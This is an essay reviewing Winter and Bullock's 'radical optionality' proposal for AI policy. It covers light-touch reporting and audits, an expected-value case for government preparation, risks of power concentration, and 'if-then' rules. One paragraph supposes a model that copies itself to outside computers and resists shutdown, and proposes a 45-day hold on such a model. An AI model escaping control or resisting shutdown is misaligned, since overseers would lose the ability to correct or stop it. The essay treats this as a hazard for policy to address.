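Winter and Bullock propose that the government avoid heavy regulation for now and learn as much as it can, as fast as it can. They call this "radical optionality" because it gives a future government more options. They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what its dangers and benefits will be, that a technology with such military uses will need some government oversight, and that building the ability to oversee it takes years.

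The measures Winter and Bullock want would barely slow developers. Companies would report safety tests and security measures to the government and publish the less sensitive information. Independent auditors would check them, and the law would protect employees who report dangers even when no company has broken a law. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned reporting rule from the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They think governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, even if a given measure has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing.

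A rough calculation supports spending on government preparation. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model with a 1 percent extinction risk appears in the next few years, and that a prepared government would remove half of that risk while an unprepared one would remove a tenth. Preparation would then lower the expected risk of extinction by 0.04 percentage points, which is worth about $1.3 trillion to Americans. Even if preparation had only a 5 percent chance of working, it would be worth about $66 billion, compared with the US testing centre's budget of $10 million a year.

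The essay came out in April 2026, and the government's improvised restrictions two months later fit its warning that an unprepared state may regulate clumsily. Its argument against restricting sooner is less convincing. The essay accepts in theory that even a small chance of extinction could outweigh any finite benefit, but doubts that this is a guide to AI policy, because AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and because authoritarian states would continue the research. It also relies on the observation that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. That record can't be used to estimate the chance that a technology will kill everyone, because no one would have survived to record one that did.

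Preparation does the most to make officials competent but the least to prevent concentration of power. A government that knows more about every frontier model, and has flexible authority over all of them, is better equipped to misuse them. Winter and Bullock suggest granting authority narrowly and having Congress and the White House oversee its use, but White House oversight would not protect against a president who wants the models for himself. The whistleblower bill they support protects disclosures to government agencies, which may not help an employee who wants to expose a secret arrangement between a company and one of those agencies.

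Waiting until regulation is clearly necessary also fails in the hard case, where the danger may never become clear. Winter and Bullock recommend "if-then" rules, which take effect only when something specified in advance happens. Such rules could help. For example, Congress might require a 45-day hold on any model that independent testers find can copy itself to outside computers and resist being shut down. Extending the hold would require new evidence and a judge's approval, and officials could use the model during the hold only for testing and defense.

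Congress would have to decide which AI abilities count as dangerous before anyone had seen them, and its record with new technology is poor. Winter and Bullock say the personal computer made a 1992 law on home taping mostly obsolete almost immediately after Congress passed it.
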